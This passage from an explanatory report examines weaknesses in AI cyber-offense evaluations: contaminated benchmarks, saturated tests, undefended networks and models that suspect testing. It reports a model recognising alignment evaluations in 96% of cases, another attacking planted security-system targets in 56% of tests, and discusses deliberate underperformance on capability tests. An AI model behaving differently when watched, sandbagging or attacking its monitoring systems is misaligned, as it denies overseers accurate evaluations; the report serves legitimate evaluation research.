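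The CGC had stronger protection because nobody outside the organisation had seen its programs before the final. That protection ended when the programs became public. Trail of Bits turned more than 100 earlier CGC programs into a test set, which researchers can use to compare how many flaws each tool finds, how quickly it finds them and which kinds it misses. The programs are still a fair test for a fuzzer, which has no memory of past solutions. A language model may have been trained on the programs, their flaws and the patches, so a high score would be much weaker evidence of its capability.

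### Tests that have become too easy

When models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which model is stronger or how far its ability extends. The longest of AISI's short tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved those six every time, so its results on them could not show how it would do on a task that takes an expert a week.

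Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Success rates already can't distinguish the two models that beat it, but their runs still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Live opponents would help with this problem, because a contest gets harder as its entrants improve. If DARPA had held the CGC every year, better attackers would have faced better patches. But scores from different years would have been hard to compare. Mayhem's score depended partly on how well the other six machines attacked and defended, so Mayhem might have scored quite differently against other rivals.

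The AIxCC challenges set a fixed upper limit, and the seven systems together had already come fairly close to it in 2025. DARPA would probably need harder challenges to compare systems built on 2026 models.

### Networks that nobody is defending

Most of these problems can make a model look weaker than it is or let it score points it hasn't earned. A test without defenders is different because the model really does break in, but it might have failed if someone had been trying to stop it.

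AISI said in July 2026 that it did not penalize models for setting off alerts in its simulated networks. On a well-guarded network, one alert can be enough for the security team to shut an attacker out. Zero Energy was better protected, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching it. A mistake in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

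Even automatic defences can lower scores substantially. Wang and colleagues first ran ExploitGym without several protections standard on modern systems, then switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 solved tasks to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The models had only one attempt at the protected versions, so more time might have recovered some of the loss.

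*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research institute RAND, recommends testing models against active defenders who can notice an attack and respond. It warns that such tests are much more complicated and expensive. Their results would also be harder to repeat, because defenders may be more alert on some runs than on others.

Opponents in the CGC fought back, but they were defending individual programs. No machine had to find an intruder who had already entered a network and was moving between computers.

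### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, the evaluation will make it look safer than it is.

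OpenAI's follow-up to the July break-in gave models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised the traps, and the zero alone doesn't show which. Astra did solve some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not given up on them.

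A model may deliberately do worse than it can on a capability test. A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily holding back, and the 96% figure comes from a test of behaviour, not hacking skill. Nor does the possibility of holding back cast doubt on a strong result such as 12 successful attacks out of 12, because a model can't break into a network without the ability to do so. It matters for low scores, particularly when a developer uses one to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

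The CGC machines could not hold back in this way, because they did not reason about why they were being tested. The language models in AIxCC might have guessed they were in a contest, but their builders would have looked for the cause if a model had done badly in rehearsal. A company testing its own model has less reason to look, since a low score may let it release the model sooner.
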